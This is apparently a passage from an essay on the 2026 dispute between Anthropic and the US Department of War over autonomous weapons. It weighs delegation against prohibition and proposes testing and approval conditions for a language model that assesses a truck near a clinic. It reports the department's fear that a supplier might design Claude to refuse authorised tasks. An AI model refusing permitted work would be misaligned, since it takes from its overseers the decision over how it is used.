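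In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making the models more reliable. His statement contains no error rate or test result, so outsiders cannot check the company's judgement. That judgement still deserves some weight, because Anthropic knows its product well and was risking a contract worth up to $200 million.

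The department's reasons were mostly about speed and authority. In the January memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On 27 February he posted that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

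Under Secretary Emil Michael added a security argument in a 2 March memo that the court quotes. He wrote that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and that the company might disable or alter the model during operations. But according to the court, it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no wish to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. Nolan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous".

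None of these reasons addresses Amodei's claim about reliability. Hegseth even called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, according to an account that the court treats as undisputed. Anthropic may be right that the model is not ready even if the department is right that a government, not its supplier, should decide how to use a weapon. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the department has to find out for itself whether a particular use would be lawful, and for that it needs evidence about how the model's decisions vary.

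President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation, but accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

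Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the judges had used a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still undecided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

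Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude, and in September Vincent reported that it expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October. But changing suppliers has not settled the question of autonomous weapons. OpenAI had agreed to a contract for all lawful purposes by February, but in July it published principles stating that its contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the principles cover OpenAI's existing work with the department.

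### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can point out that people can also die while a weapon waits for human approval, for example when a missile is approaching a ship. A drone that loses its link has to abandon its mission or act alone, so an enemy who can jam the link can defeat any weapon that needs remote approval. Some tasks are also narrow enough to leave little to misjudge, such as stopping a fast object heading for a ship in empty sea.

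They can add that people make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. If a weapon made fewer such errors than a crew, requiring the crew's approval would lead to more civilian deaths.

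These are strong arguments for some automation, but weaker ones for using language models. The narrower the task, the less it needs a model that can interpret free text. Navies, for example, have long used conventional software to defend ships against missiles. A language model is most useful when a scene needs interpretation, as it does near the clinic, but its answers are harder to test in those cases. A model that reasons at length before answering may also lose some of the speed that justified delegating the decision.

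### The case for prohibition

The most principled argument for a ban is that a person should decide whether to kill another person and answer for that decision. A model cannot bear responsibility, even if it gives the same result in a thousand runs. This argument can support the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, whatever the weapons' error rate.

Supporters of a ban also have a practical argument. A rule that permits autonomous weapons above some level of reliability depends on someone measuring that reliability honestly, often in secret and under pressure to field the weapon quickly. Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive's requirements are set by department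 policy, not by statute. Supporters of a ban can reasonably doubt that the department would keep to a threshold in these conditions. Opponents can reply that a ban would be just as hard to verify, since an update could turn a weapon that needs human approval into one that doesn't.

### Whether either case depends on the consistency evidence

The argument about responsibility applies however consistent models are, but Amodei's objection concerns what frontier systems can do today, and better test results could remove it. A case for a permanent ban that relies mainly on inconsistency may therefore stop holding if models improve.

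Nobody can assess the claim that delegation would save civilians without knowing how often a weapon and a crew each make wrongful attacks. Waiting can do harm when events move quickly or communications are lost, but acting is better only if the model can distinguish threats from harmless objects.

The truck case shows what happens when it can't. Let t be the chance that the tube is a mortar, W the harm if nobody stops a mortar crew, and H the harm of attacking a harmless truck. The prompt is the same whether the tube is a mortar or a drainpipe, so the model has the same chance, e, of answering "engage" in both cases. Compared with always holding fire, following the model has an expected benefit of

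e × [tW − (1 − t)H].

If the term in brackets is negative, always holding is better than following the model, and if it is positive, always attacking is better. A model that switches between the two answers can't beat the better of these policies, because its choice contains no information about the tube. Making the model more consistent wouldn't add that information, but another drone pass might. The calculation also omits the law, which may forbid the attack whatever the expected benefit.

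### Findings on the truck near the clinic

Suppose the force's lawyers have decided that "hold" is the only lawful answer until someone identifies the tube. The reviewer could use the 40 runs described earlier, 20 with each wording, to defend a different finding for each role.

The force may provisionally use the model to summarise reports during a trial, provided that the map shows the clinic independently of the summary and officers read the original report before any attack. The model must describe the tube as the observer did and must not suggest an action. The forty runs tested only the model's decisions, so they are not evidence that its summaries are complete. Full approval requires testing how often the summaries omit the clinic or make the tube sound more like a weapon than the observer did.

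**The model may be approved to make recommendations only as a check on the officer.** It may not recommend "engage" for an unidentified object near a protected site. Once an officer has recorded her own decision to attack, the model may object or propose another drone pass. A mistaken objection would usually cause a delay, and if the model failed to object, her decision would stand. She may still become less careful because she expects the model to object, so the trial has to measure that too. A force that wants the model to make full recommendations would need about 5,000 independent cases without a wrongful "engage", and evidence that its own officers catch errors as often as the cadets did.

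The test results justify refusing to let the model select and attack targets. Under wording B, it answered "engage" in 14 of 20 runs. Twenty runs are far too few to approve a weapon, but they are enough to reject this one because they rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of "engage" answers much below 46% under that wording. The supplier could reply that the model would always hold fire on this truck with wording A and temperature zero, but that would fix only this case and wouldn't show what the model would do with the next truck. If the force wants a weapon that holds fire until someone has identified the object, ordinary software can enforce that rule without the model.

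Each approval should lapse, and a new review begin, if any of the following happens:

- The force or its supplier changes the model, the standing instructions, the template, the search software or the serving hardware.
- Commanders want to use the system in another area or language, on another kind of target, or in another role.
- The answers to a fixed set of test reports, which the force reruns every week, move outside the range found in the original test.
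- Officers start approving recommendations more often, or more quickly, than they did in the trial.
- The system contributes to a wrongful attack or a near miss, or an enemy finds a way to manipulate its answers.

Model changes will probably be the most frequent trigger for a new review. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud providers and the department test each replacement before approving it for use. The department's January memo calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of public release, so a reviewer may have less than a month for each new version. Finishing in that time is feasible if the test reports already exist. Lawyers would need about 167 hours to mark 5,000 reports at two minutes each, and the force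 could reuse them as long as no supplier had seen them.
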